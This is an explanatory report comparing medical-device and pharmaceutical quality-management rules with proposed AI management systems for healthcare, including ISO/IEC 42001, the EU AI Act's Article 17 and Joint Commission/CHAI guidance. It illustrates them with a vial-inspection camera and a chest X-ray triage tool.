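# Applying medical-device and pharmaceutical quality systems to AI in healthcare: what carries over and what does not

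## What is a quality-management system, and how do device makers and drug makers use one?

A quality-management system (QMS) is an organisation's documented procedures, roles and records for making sure its products or services meet requirements. In the United States and the European Union, the law requires makers of medical devices and medicines to run one, and government inspectors check that they do. The system covers a product from its design to its withdrawal, including how the company tests it, buys parts for it, makes it, changes it and answers complaints about it.

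Hospitals, standards bodies and regulators now propose similar systems for AI in healthcare. The best-known texts are the standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. How well the older methods suit AI depends on what they control and what they assume about the product, as two examples help to show. In a drug factory, a camera photographs every glass vial of an injectable medicine, and a model rejects the vials that look cracked, badly sealed or contaminated with particles. In a hospital, a tool reads chest X-rays as they arrive and flags those that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist opens them first. Both models pick out suspect images, but they come under different rules.

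### The usual parts

*Implementing quality management systems to close the AI translation gap* (Overgaard, Graham and colleagues, 2023) groups the parts of a QMS into three categories: people and culture, process and data, and validated technology. *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2008), a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) usually known as Q10, gives a finer breakdown. The ICH brought together drug regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan and the United States.

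Under Q10, senior management is responsible for the whole system. It decides who may approve what, provides staff and money, and makes sure staff can report problems to it. Document control ensures that everyone uses the current approved version of each procedure, and the records staff make as they work are the evidence that they followed it.

Risk management is part of every other activity in the system. Staff identify how a product could cause harm, judge how serious and how likely each harm is, reduce the risk and keep monitoring it after release. With the X-ray tool, one hazard is that the model misses a collapsed lung and the film then waits behind all the flagged ones. A limit on how long any film may wait would reduce that risk without changing the model.

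Supplier control extends the quality system to purchased goods and services, for which the buyer remains ultimately responsible. The buyer assesses a supplier before choosing it, agrees with it in writing on who does what, and monitors what it delivers.

Validation is documented evidence that a product or process does what its intended use requires. The intended use covers the stated purpose, users and conditions. Before running the test, the company sets acceptance criteria, which are the results it must reach. In machine learning, by contrast, a "validation dataset" is data for tuning a model during development.

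The remaining parts deal with what happens after approval. Under change control, staff propose, assess, test, approve and record a change before it takes effect. Q10 also calls for a check afterwards, which in the edition published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must confirm that the change met its aim and did not damage quality. Complaint handling collects reports from users. Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is the procedure for finding and removing the cause of a problem, then checking that the problem does not return. If the factory camera passes a cracked vial, throwing the vial away corrects only that error. CAPA would mean finding, for example, that a lamp had dimmed, replacing it and adding a daily brightness check.

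Internal auditors check whether colleagues follow the procedures. In management review, senior staff go through complaints, recalls, audit findings and recent changes, and decide what to improve. A complaint can lead to a corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which can lead to a change, which can require the product to be validated again.

### Device makers control the design

US good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for devices took effect in December 1978, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, cites an agency study of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, which concluded that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of them. That judgement was made with hindsight, but it pointed to a problem that careful production could not fix. Congress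 authorised design controls in 1990, and they took effect in 1997.

Tartal explains the steps with an invented device that has to be "portable". The company first turns this into a measurable requirement, called a design input. It writes 3 lb ± 1 kg, notices the mixed units and changes the requirement to 3 lb ± 1 lb. The design outputs are the device, which weighs 3.2 lb, and the documents for making it. At a design review, the team realises that lifeguards and Coast Guard crews will carry the device with other equipment, so it adds a design input requiring the device to fit a particular emergency bag.

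The team then verifies the design by comparing outputs with inputs. They pack the device into a real bag, and it fits. For validation, Coast Guard personnel at several locations carry production units in their bags and report that the extra weight is negligible. Tartal describes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". The company transfers the design to manufacturing after showing that the factory can meet the specification. If the design later changes, such as by moving the device to a life-vest pocket, the company verifies and validates it again.

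For the X-ray tool, verification might show that the software accepts the hospital's image files and reaches a specified detection rate on a test set. Validation would have to show that the tool meets radiologists' needs in a working department. The tool could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it flagged so many normal X-rays that the staff stopped looking at the flags.

A product's stated use determines which evidence counts. Murali, Thakor and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, give an example from microbiology, where a test that correctly identifies a bacterium does not necessarily show which antibiotics will work against it. Similarly, evidence that a tool puts X-rays in a sensible order does not show that it can diagnose without a radiologist.

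The current US rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. *Part 820—Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), is short because it incorporates most of its requirements from ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for medical devices. The United States sorts devices into Classes I, II and III by rising risk. Design requirements apply to every Class II and III device and to only a few Class I devices, including any automated with software. If a manufacturer fails to meet an applicable requirement, the device is legally "adulterated", even if nobody has found a fault in it.

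An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from FDA inspection, according to the agency's FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule did not allow. The agency reasons that manufacturers already give these documents to other regulators.

The new rule also incorporates risk management throughout, whereas the old regulation explicitly addressed it in a single clause, according to an FDA spokesperson cited in RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition*. Under the companion standard for risk management, ISO 14971, a device maker lists hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces the risks, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale.

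### Drug makers control the process and release each batch

A medicine's formula is settled before it goes on sale, but one batch can still come out different from the last: too weak, contaminated or in the wrong box. The US rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for drugs are mostly meant to prevent that. They are in Title 21 of the federal regulations, with the definitions in Part 210 and the main requirements in eCFR's *Part 211—Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978).

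Part 211 gives a quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, procedures and finished batches. Q10 describes this unit as independent, which is meant to keep the people who must meet a production target from deciding whether the product is good enough. Production staff work from written procedures that the quality unit has approved, and they must record and justify any deviation. One person prepares and signs the master record for a product, and a second person independently checks and signs it. Each batch gets its own record of dates, equipment, weights, test results and the people who did or checked each significant step.

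Before a batch is released, a laboratory must confirm that it meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. The quality unit also reviews all the production records. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate it and check other batches that may share the fault. The company keeps a reserve sample of every batch, usually until a year after the expiry date, so it can test the product if doubts arise later.

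In the EU, each batch of a medicine needs final certification by a named individual, the Qualified Person, a process covered by the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's GMP guide. According to GMP-Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person must ensure that the batch was made and checked in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and GMP. Because nobody could do all that checking alone, the annex lets the Qualified Person rely on the quality system and on colleagues, provided that he or she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded", as quoted in *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*.

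GMP has much less to do with how a company developed the product. The ICH acknowledges in Q10 that regional GMP rules do not explicitly cover some stages of a product's life, such as development. Q10 fills the gap with one model that runs from development to discontinuation. It came into effect in the EU in June 2008, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q10 on pharmaceutical quality system* (2014), but whatever in it goes beyond existing GMP is optional. Regulators judge a medicine's design mainly through clinical trials before approval, a different kind of control from a device maker's design file.

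Drug makers focus mainly on whether each batch matches the approved product, while device makers focus mainly on whether the approved design was right to begin with. This is a difference of emphasis, since device makers also have to control production, and the FDA has tried to bring the two sets of rules closer. In *Guidance for Industry*, a draft on quality systems for drug makers, the agency noted that its drug GMP rules had seen no major revision since 1978 and that it needed to harmonise them with its device rules.

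### Software moves the risk into design

Quality management for software is almost entirely about design. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) notes that manufacturing software consists of copying it, and that copies are easy to verify. Thousands of copies will behave exactly like the original, so the hard part is getting the original right.

Testing each batch before release, the drug maker's strongest tool, therefore finds very little in software. The device rule allows a "batch" to be a single software version, but comparing a new copy of the X-ray tool with the master file would show only that the copy is accurate. If the model tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients who are lying down, every hospital with that version has the same weakness at the same time, whereas a bad batch of vials harms only the patients who receive it.

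The FDA also points out that programs branch, following different instructions for different inputs. A fault on a rarely used path can therefore stay hidden until long after release, then appear without the warning that a worn hardware part may give. Testing alone cannot normally show that a program is complete and correct. The agency therefore wants tighter control over software development than over hardware, with reviews and inspections at each stage as well as tests at the end.

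The guidance's recall figures give some support to this advice. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures, and 192 of those (79%) involved defects introduced by changes made after the software was first on the market. Many of those changes were presumably meant as improvements. The guidance therefore tells developers to re-establish validation after any change, even a small one, and to test the parts of the program they did not touch. The figures date from a time when programmers wrote device software by hand, and they leave out faults that never led to a recall.

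The agency rightly points out that software does not wear out, and neither does an AI model with fixed parameters. But the model's results may get worse without any change to its code, because the patients, scanners and hospital routines around it can change.

Device makers use IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software. It has chapters on development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management (keeping track of which version is which) and problem resolution. Makers assign their software to safety class A, B or C according to the harm a failure could cause, and higher classes require stricter controls. They must assume that the probability of software failure is 1 when choosing the class, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation. The standard does not cover validation of the finished device, according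 to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide*, so a company could follow it closely and still build a device that does not meet its users' needs.

The edition of IEC 62304 in use dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a second edition that would replace the three classes with two levels and also cover health software that is not a medical device. This edition is still a draft, although Med Device Online's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs*, a column from August 2026, treats it as if it already existed. The Johner Institute expects no final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029.

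### Three places where AI meets these rules

A company that sells the X-ray tool as a medical device is a device manufacturer and must follow the whole device rule, from design inputs to complaint files. If it builds the tool on someone else's software, it is still responsible for showing that the whole tool works for its intended use.

The vial camera is factory equipment, not a medical device, and comes under drug GMP. Part 211 allows drug makers to use automatic equipment, including computers, as long as they routinely calibrate, inspect or check it under a written programme and keep the records. They must also check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, at a frequency that depends on the system's complexity and reliability. A machine may perform certain steps that would otherwise need one person to act and another to check, but a person must still confirm that the machine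 performed them properly. The FDA did not write these clauses specifically for AI, and EU regulators have since drafted an Annex 22 to their GMP guide that deals with AI models directly.

Hospitals are the hardest case to classify. Part 820 defines a manufacturer broadly enough to include anyone who designs a finished device, but in its overview, the FDA applies the rule to manufacturers who intend to distribute devices commercially. A hospital team that writes an X-ray tool only for its own wards doesn't distribute it commercially, so it may have no duty to run a QMS. A hospital that buys such a tool is normally just a user, but altering the tool could make it a remanufacturer, which the rule also covers. Remanufacturers are those whose work on a finished device significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. Retraining a purchased model on local X-rays might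 meet that description.

Overgaard and colleagues, at the Mayo Clinic and Duke University, want hospitals to set up a QMS whether or not the law requires one. They write that hospital AI often begins as an isolated research or improvement project. When the model looks good enough for patients, the team discovers that it lacks the records regulators expect and has to go back over its work. They propose adding controls in stages. Teams would experiment freely early on, add design controls and risk management once the model becomes a product, and add monitoring and change management when clinicians start to use it. They argue for this approach but do not compare hospitals with and without a QMS. The proposal does address a practical problem, since a change in the regulations or in a tool's purpose can turn unregulated software into a regulated device.

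Factories and hospitals also differ in how soon they can find out whether the model was right. If the camera rejects a vial, an inspector can take it off the line, examine it under good light and, if necessary, open it. This takes a few minutes and uses up at most one vial. The factory can also run vials with known defects past the camera every morning and count how many it catches.

A hospital cannot do that with patients. A CT scan would settle most doubtful X-rays, but doctors order one for only some patients. A small lung collapse may heal before anyone notices it, and a patient the tool wrongly cleared may turn up three days later at another hospital, whose records never reach the first. For many X-rays, the only available standard is the radiologist's own reading, which may also be wrong.

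## What do the proposed AI management systems for healthcare take from device and drug rules?

The proposals borrow mostly from device makers' quality systems and very little from drug makers'. They repeat the duties to state an intended use, manage risk, test the product and monitor it. None of the proposals requires an independent unit that can stop a model from going into use, as a drug maker's quality unit can stop a batch. They add subjects that the older rules barely cover, chiefly the data behind a model and the model's effects on people's rights.

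### Who has to do what

Of the main texts, only Article 17 of the EU's AI Act has the force of law. It requires the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it under its own name, to run a QMS. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024) explains that the QMS links the provider's other duties, including technical documentation, corrective action, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. An AI tool that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic software meets this condition, so the company selling the X-ray tool in Europe should expect to come under Article 17.

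ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is voluntary and open to organisations in any industry. Organisations that want a certificate must define their role (for example, whether they make the AI or only use it), adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Much of the rest, including document control, internal audit, management review and corrective action, would be familiar to anyone who has worked under Q10. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. An organisation may leave a control out if it records why.

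In 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance for US hospitals, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI's members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance covers both clinical tools and administrative ones, such as scheduling or billing software, which device rules mostly don't cover. Its seven elements are governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

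That guidance has since grown into a certification scheme. On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released "playbooks" with baseline controls and examples for hospitals to adapt, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. The playbooks cover policy, organisational structure, resources, the AI life cycle, risk and impact, data, third parties and training. These headings are similar to those in the annex of ISO/IEC 42001, so a hospital that works through the playbooks will have addressed many of the same topics.

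Overgaard and colleagues, whose staged QMS for hospitals predates the American guidance, borrow more directly from industry, down to the device company's CAPA procedure.

### The older rules and the new ones side by side

The table compares the two older systems with the two AI texts that apply across industries. "Copied" means the AI text has the same kind of duty, "weakened" means it has a less demanding one, "missing" means it has no such duty, and "new" means it has a duty that neither older system has.

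| | ISO 13485 (devices) | Drug GMP | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Article 17 and linked articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Basis for design inputs and validation | Mostly settled in the medicine's authorisation; equipment must suit its use | **Weakened:** an annex control, which an organisation can exclude with reasons | **Copied:** called "intended purpose" |
| **Risk** | Harm to patients and users | Little in Part 211; Q10 adds risk management | **Copied and widened:** consequences for the organisation, individuals and society | **Copied and widened:** health, safety and fundamental rights |
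| **Data** | Rules for quality records, none for training data | Rules for laboratory and batch data, none for training data | **New:** controls on the quality, origin and preparation of data | **New:** procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data |
| **Validation** | Design must meet users' needs; software that runs the quality system also needs validation | Controlled processes, plus tests on each batch | **Weakened:** an annex control; the organisation sets the tests and criteria | **Copied:** tests before, during and after development |
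| **Change** | Review, verify, validate where appropriate and approve before use | Quality unit approves changes to procedures | **Weakened:** plan and control changes, with no set approval step | **Copied:** a procedure for managing modifications |
| **Records** | A file for each device type, plus production records | A signed record for each batch | **Copied** in outline | **Copied**, with automatic logs added |
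| **Suppliers** | Assess, select and monitor according to risk | Test or verify materials before use | **Copied**, as an annex control | **Copied** in part; **new** duties on the suppliers themselves |
| **Monitoring** | Complaints and experience after sale | Complaints, stability tests and a yearly product review | **Copied:** the organisation decides what to measure | **Copied:** monitoring after sale and incident reports |
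| **CAPA** | Separate procedures for correction and prevention | Investigate discrepancies; Q10 adds CAPA | **Copied** for correction; prevention falls under risk planning | **Weakened:** a duty to correct, withdraw or recall, with no separate duty to prevent |
| **Independent approval** | A named person authorises release but need not be independent | Quality unit can reject any batch | **Missing:** auditors must be impartial, but no independent person approves a model | **Missing** inside the company; an outside body assesses most AI devices |
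| **Effects on people and society** | Safety only | Safety only | **New:** a documented impact assessment | **New:** fundamental rights are part of risk management |

The two AI texts are weaker in different ways. ISO/IEC 42001 covers nearly every row but leaves the organisation to decide how strict to be. A crosswalk from NIST, the US standards agency, matches the standard's clauses on risk assessment and treatment to a practice in which an organisation sets its level of risk management according to its own "risk tolerance". This flexibility suits a standard meant for banks and retailers as well as hospitals, but it also means that two hospitals could hold the same certificate while accepting very different rates of missed lung collapse. Article 17 leaves less discretion, because the QMS has to ensure that the product meets legal requirements set elsewhere in the Act.

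Neither text includes the drug maker's independent quality unit. This omission comes from the device rules, since ISO 13485 requires a record of who authorised a product's release but does not require that person to be independent of those who made it. Device makers can manage without a quality unit partly because an outside body checks their work, but hospitals usually have no such check on the tools they build. If the radiology department develops the X-ray tool, wants it used and also signs off the test results, nobody in the process has a reason to reject it.

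### What is new: data and effects on people

Under device and drug rules, data serve mostly as evidence about a product. In machine learning, data also shape the product itself, because a model learns from its training examples and picks up their faults. The AI Act therefore sets quality criteria for the data that developers use to train, tune and test high-risk systems. This is similar to drug manufacturing, where staff test or verify each lot of an ingredient before using it.

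The comparison works less well for setting specifications. A chemist can define the purity of an ingredient without knowing which patients will take the medicine, but whether a set of X-rays is suitable depends on where the hospital will use the tool. Images of upright outpatients may work very well for one department but poorly for an intensive care unit, where patients are X-rayed lying in bed with a portable machine.

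ISO/IEC 42001 also requires the organisation to carry out and document an AI system impact assessment, which covers the system's potential effects on individuals, groups and society. A device maker's risk file would already list a delayed diagnosis as a possible harm from the X-ray tool. The impact assessment should also identify which patients would be delayed. If the tool misses more collapsed lungs in one group, more patients in that group will wait behind those whose X-rays it flagged, even if the average waiting time has fallen. The standard does not set a level of unequal performance at which the tool must not be used.

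The EU gives a similar reason for adding AI rules to device law. A recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lists risks that the Act addresses but product law does not specifically cover. They include bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency.

The amendment also strengthens control over suppliers. Under ISO 13485 or GMP, a buyer can demand information from a supplier only through a contract. The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. A breach can lead to a fine. Tools and components published under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. Unlike American device rules, the amended Act would give a company that builds an X-ray tool on someone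 else's foundation model a legal basis for asking how that model behaves.

Device rules already apply to some AI that isn't used in patient care. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* (Knott, Krebs and Kerscher, 2026) cites a clause of ISO 13485 that requires validation of any software affecting product quality, whether or not the software is a medical device. A device maker that uses a language model to sort complaints would therefore have to show that the model sorts them correctly.

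### Device terms in a hospital

Overgaard and colleagues give hospitals a glossary of terms from device and software regulation, including three kinds of "qualification" that factories use when they install equipment. Installation qualification shows that the software is correctly installed where it will run. For the X-ray tool, staff would check that the right version is connected to the right image archive. Operational qualification shows that the software works as intended, so staff would send test films through and check whether the flagged ones move up the queue. Performance qualification shows that it meets users' requirements, which here would mean that radiologists open urgent films sooner.

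This sequence carries over well because it separates faults that hospitals tend to discover all at once, after a tool goes live. Overgaard and colleagues also propose an inventory of every algorithm in use and a back-up process for when staff have to switch a tool off. Without the inventory, a hospital that learns of a faulty model can't be sure which wards are using it.

Joint Commission and CHAI focus more on what a hospital can do with a product it did not make. Before buying, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or tune the tool on a sample that resembles local patients. For tools already in use, they borrow the device maker's practice of matching effort to risk. The hospital should check a tool more often the closer it is to a decision about care, so the X-ray tool would need more frequent checks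 than one that books appointments.

Change control is weaker under the guidance than in a device company. The guidance tells hospitals to set up a channel for vendors to report updates, so that staff can run an extra performance check if needed. But staff may hear about an update only when the new version is already analyzing images, and the guidance gives them no power to delay it. Hospitals would have to negotiate that power in the purchase contract.

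Incident reporting is also deliberately weaker than it is for devices. Device makers have a legal duty to report certain serious events to regulators. Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to report voluntarily, with their identity concealed, to an independent body that can look for patterns across institutions. If the tool is a regulated device, hospitals should also use the FDA's channels. The argument for voluntary reporting is that staff will be more open if a report can't be used against them, and that a new legal duty might slow useful innovation. But voluntary reports can't show how often a tool fails, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. The 2025 guidance treated safety-event reporting as a separate element. The playbooks don't give it one of their eight headings, though they may cover it under the life cycle or feedback.

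The practical obstacle is hospitals' capacity to run these systems. Overgaard and colleagues warn that hospital leaders may understand clinical research well and still be unprepared to oversee software as a regulated product. Small hospitals and community clinics have fewer specialists to draw on. The guidance therefore allows hospitals to rely on outside monitoring services, including dashboards that the vendor provides. A clinic without a data scientist may have no better choice than a vendor's dashboard, but it would then depend on the company that sold the tool to evaluate it.

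### A certified hospital can still use a bad tool

When auditors certify an organisation, they look at policies, interview people and sample records to check whether it has the required procedures and whether staff follow them. When a regulator authorises a product, it examines evidence about that product, such as how many collapsed lungs the X-ray tool found in a defined set of films, and what its maker claims it can do.

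ISO/IEC 42001 certification applies to the whole organisation rather than a single model, as Dalhousie University's *Responsible AI by Design* explains. The Joint Commission's scheme also applies to the whole organisation and does not validate or certify individual AI tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The scheme's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Hospitals can apply without holding the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

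Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey group, was the first health network to earn the certificate, according to its July announcement, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). A patient there can reasonably conclude from the certificate that the network has people and procedures for overseeing its AI, but not that the tool reading a particular X-ray is accurate.

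Authorising a product does not ensure that it will work well in a particular hospital. Most AI-enabled devices in the United States have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) notes that this route often does not require a clinical trial. Even a well-tested tool can perform poorly if nobody has trained the hospital's radiologists to use it or connected it properly to the image archive.

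Device law addresses both problems by requiring a quality system and, for most higher-risk products, a product assessment. ISO 13485 covers only the quality system, and much of its effect depends on inspections and product reviews. A hospital that voluntarily adopts a similar standard gets the procedures without the inspections or reviews.

An AI management system also brings paperwork. Knott and colleagues, who work at German cancer centres, report from their own experience that a medium-sized or large centre spends thousands of staff hours a year preparing for one existing certification, much of it on repetitive document review. They present this as anecdotal. Still, a hospital considering another certificate would want to know how many of its existing records the auditors will accept.

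### How Article 17 fits into a device maker's existing system

Most European device makers base their QMS on ISO 13485, and they do not need a second one for the AI Act. Article 17(3) lets companies that must run a QMS under other EU product law include the Act's requirements in that system. Aboy and colleagues expect device makers to keep ISO 13485 and add what is missing, without necessarily adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

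The company that sells the X-ray tool would keep most of its existing procedures, with only small changes to document control, complaint handling and CAPA. It would have to write procedures for collecting, labelling and storing its training images, and extend its risk file to cover bias and effects on fundamental rights. It can keep a single technical file for both laws. The AI part of that file must explain the main design choices, the training method and the computing resources used, even when the AI is a minor component of the device. Aboy and colleagues consider this substantially more than the FDA asks for, and they worry about the burden on small companies.

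Under Article 17 of the amended Act, a provider should apply the requirements in proportion to the size of its organisation. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified QMS, but every provider must keep the rigour needed for its system to comply with the Act.

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies review most higher-risk devices and their makers' quality systems. The EU's amendment now states explicitly that this review must include the QMS required by Article 17, a change its recitals call a technical correction. The notified body also checks the tool against the Act's product requirements. A single procedure therefore covers both the AI device and its maker's QMS, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the Joint Commission's certificate offers.

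For AI in medical devices and other products under similar EU laws, these duties begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided. The amendment that delayed them came into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives the new start date. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older articles, including the one by Aboy and colleagues, give dates that no longer apply.

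A tool already on sale before August 2028 is exempt from these rules until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new copies of the same model. The exemption spares companies from redoing old work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid retraining an ageing model, even when that might improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Whether this deadline applies to tools sold to public hospitals may depend on how each country classifies its hospitals.

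Duties under the AI Act could still be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the matching parts of the Act, including Article 17. It must also publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on combining the two quality systems. A device maker that starts now can safely work on its data procedures, which device law does not cover in any detail. Rewriting the parts that overlap would be riskier.

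Article 17 probably won't apply to the vial camera. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and an automatic inspection line is likely to count as machinery. The Act now also excludes AI that companies use only for non-safety aspects of quality control, but this exclusion is less certain to cover the camera, because a cracked vial that it misses could harm a patient. The Commission must still add AI requirements that reflect Article 17 to the machinery rules by August 2028, so the camera's supplier may have similar duties under those rules.

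### Should academic medical centres have their own rules?

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks that neither device law nor voluntary guidance suits AI models that academic medical centres develop for their own use. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued that Congress should create a specific framework for them. He would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan, but that is too small a group to show much about opinion in the field.

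Under current American rules, a hospital may need no QMS for a tool used only on its own wards, but it takes on a manufacturer's full obligations if it distributes the tool commercially, and there is little in between. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that some companies have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation, while others design products to fall outside FDA regulation. It also says that the FDA's framework is designed for static tools with specific uses, and that makers still have limited freedom to update a model without a new submission. These complaints are about commercial products, but a hospital department with a small software team would presumably find the process even harder.

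Unlike most vendors, academic centres also hold the patients' records, employ the clinicians who use the tool and can often find out what happened to the patients afterwards. Rules designed for them could require less evidence before use and more follow-up on their own wards. UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) suggests a related idea, the regulatory sandbox, which lets developers try a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The letter comes from the University of California's health system, which includes six academic health centres.

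The main objection to lighter rules for hospitals that build their own tools is that a missed lung collapse does the same harm whoever wrote the software. A teaching hospital that builds its own tool is the developer, the customer and the judge of the results, and its researchers may stand to gain publications or a future company if the tool does well. Lighter rules would remove outside scrutiny where internal scrutiny is weakest. Congress could address this by requiring a review unit that is independent of the developers and can reject a model, much as drug good manufacturing practice (GMP) does for batches. This would add to the cost, though a large centre could probably afford it.

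Such a regime would also be hard to keep within its boundaries. Academic centres run networks of smaller hospitals, and a model that works at the main site may soon be used at a community hospital with different scanners and no radiologist at night. Congress would have to decide whether that still counts as the centre's own use. If it does, the new site may lack the follow-up that justified lighter rules, and if it doesn't, community hospitals may have to wait for a commercial version or go without.

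Other doctors and policy researchers would draw the line by what the AI does. Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter propose that the federal government license clinical AI through a new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. They think licensing matters most for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without human supervision. Their approach follows risk more closely than Gottlieb's boundary does, because a tool that only reorders a radiologist's queue needs less control than one that acts alone, wherever it was built. But it would also take longer to set up, since the government would need staff and expertise it does not have. Gottlieb is right that hospital-built models fall into a gap, but his case for applying the new rules to academic centres is weaker, because their models are unlikely to stay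 there.

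## Can an AI model be validated as a manufacturing process is?

Someone has to show that an AI model works in a factory or hospital, whatever rules end up applying. A factory can validate a static model, one whose parameters do not change in use, with much the same methods it uses for the rest of its production line. A hospital can follow the same procedure but often cannot get the test material, because it cannot produce cases of a condition such as a collapsed lung on demand. Good results at one hospital are also weak evidence that the model will work at another.

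### How factories qualify equipment and processes

Factories usually validate equipment in three steps, called installation, operational and performance qualification. The definitions here come from *Quality Management Systems* (2004), process validation guidance from the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a group of device regulators and companies. In installation qualification, engineers confirm that the equipment matches its specification. For the vial camera, they would check the lens, the lamps, the software version and the calibration that converts pixels to millimetres. In operational qualification, they run the process at the limits of its permitted settings, such as the fastest line speed and the dimmest lighting, and confirm that the results are still acceptable. In performance qualification, they run it under ordinary production conditions, often enough to show that the results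 stay consistent.

Overgaard and colleagues gave hospitals the same three terms, but they described operational qualification less strictly, as showing that the software works as intended. In manufacturing, operational qualification includes testing under worst-case conditions. A hospital that did the same would test the X-ray tool on underexposed films, rotated films and films of patients who could not sit up.

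GHTF lets staff check each result instead of validating the process, provided the check is reliable and affordable. Both example models need validation under this rule. Someone could re-inspect every vial after the camera, but then the camera would save no work. A hospital cannot confirm the correct reading of most of its X-rays. GHTF also says a supplier's own test results are usually not enough, because the company using the equipment has to decide whether it suits a particular product.

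Drug makers fit these steps into a longer sequence, which FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides into three stages:

- **Process design.** The company learns which variations in ingredients, equipment and settings affect the medicine, and decides how to control them.
- **Process qualification.** The company qualifies the building and equipment, then makes commercial batches with its regular staff and takes more samples than usual. The quality unit approves the plan and its acceptance criteria beforehand, and the company cannot sell the medicine until it completes this stage.
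- **Continued process verification.** For as long as the company makes the medicine, it collects production data and looks for signs that the process is changing.

The final test of an AI model most resembles process qualification. The FDA warns that a company may not have adequate assurance if it concentrates on qualification without understanding the process and what makes it vary. That understanding is harder to get with deep learning. An engineer can usually explain why a damp ingredient spoils a tablet, but nobody can list in the same way the variations in an X-ray that will cause errors in a network with millions of parameters. The final test therefore has to provide assurance that a drug maker would get partly from process design.

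### A product, a process or an operator?

If a model is treated as a product, it is a file with a version number, and one thorough test covers every copy. This view is enough for checking that the right version is running, but it doesn't help predict how the model will handle new images.

If a model is a process, it has to turn variable inputs, such as vials or X-rays, into results reliably across the full range it will receive. Testers then need to use a wide range of inputs, justify their sample size statistically, and keep checking the model once it is in use.

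If a model is treated as an operator, it should have to pass a test, as human inspectors do. Drug makers test inspectors on a kit of vials with known defects, and *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* describes an annual requalification that takes inspection time and fatigue into account. The EU's rules for sterile medicines, as quoted by PDA Letter, already set similar requirements for machines. Automated inspection must detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection does, and staff must test the equipment with representative defects before start-up and at intervals during each batch.

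Passing a test on a kit of defective vials is stronger evidence of competence for a human inspector than for an AI model. An inspector who passes will probably notice a kind of damage that was not in the kit, or at least ask a colleague about it. A model may pass by detecting something that merely accompanied the defects. For example, if technicians made all the cracked test vials from one lot of slightly greener glass, the model might be detecting the tint rather than the cracks.

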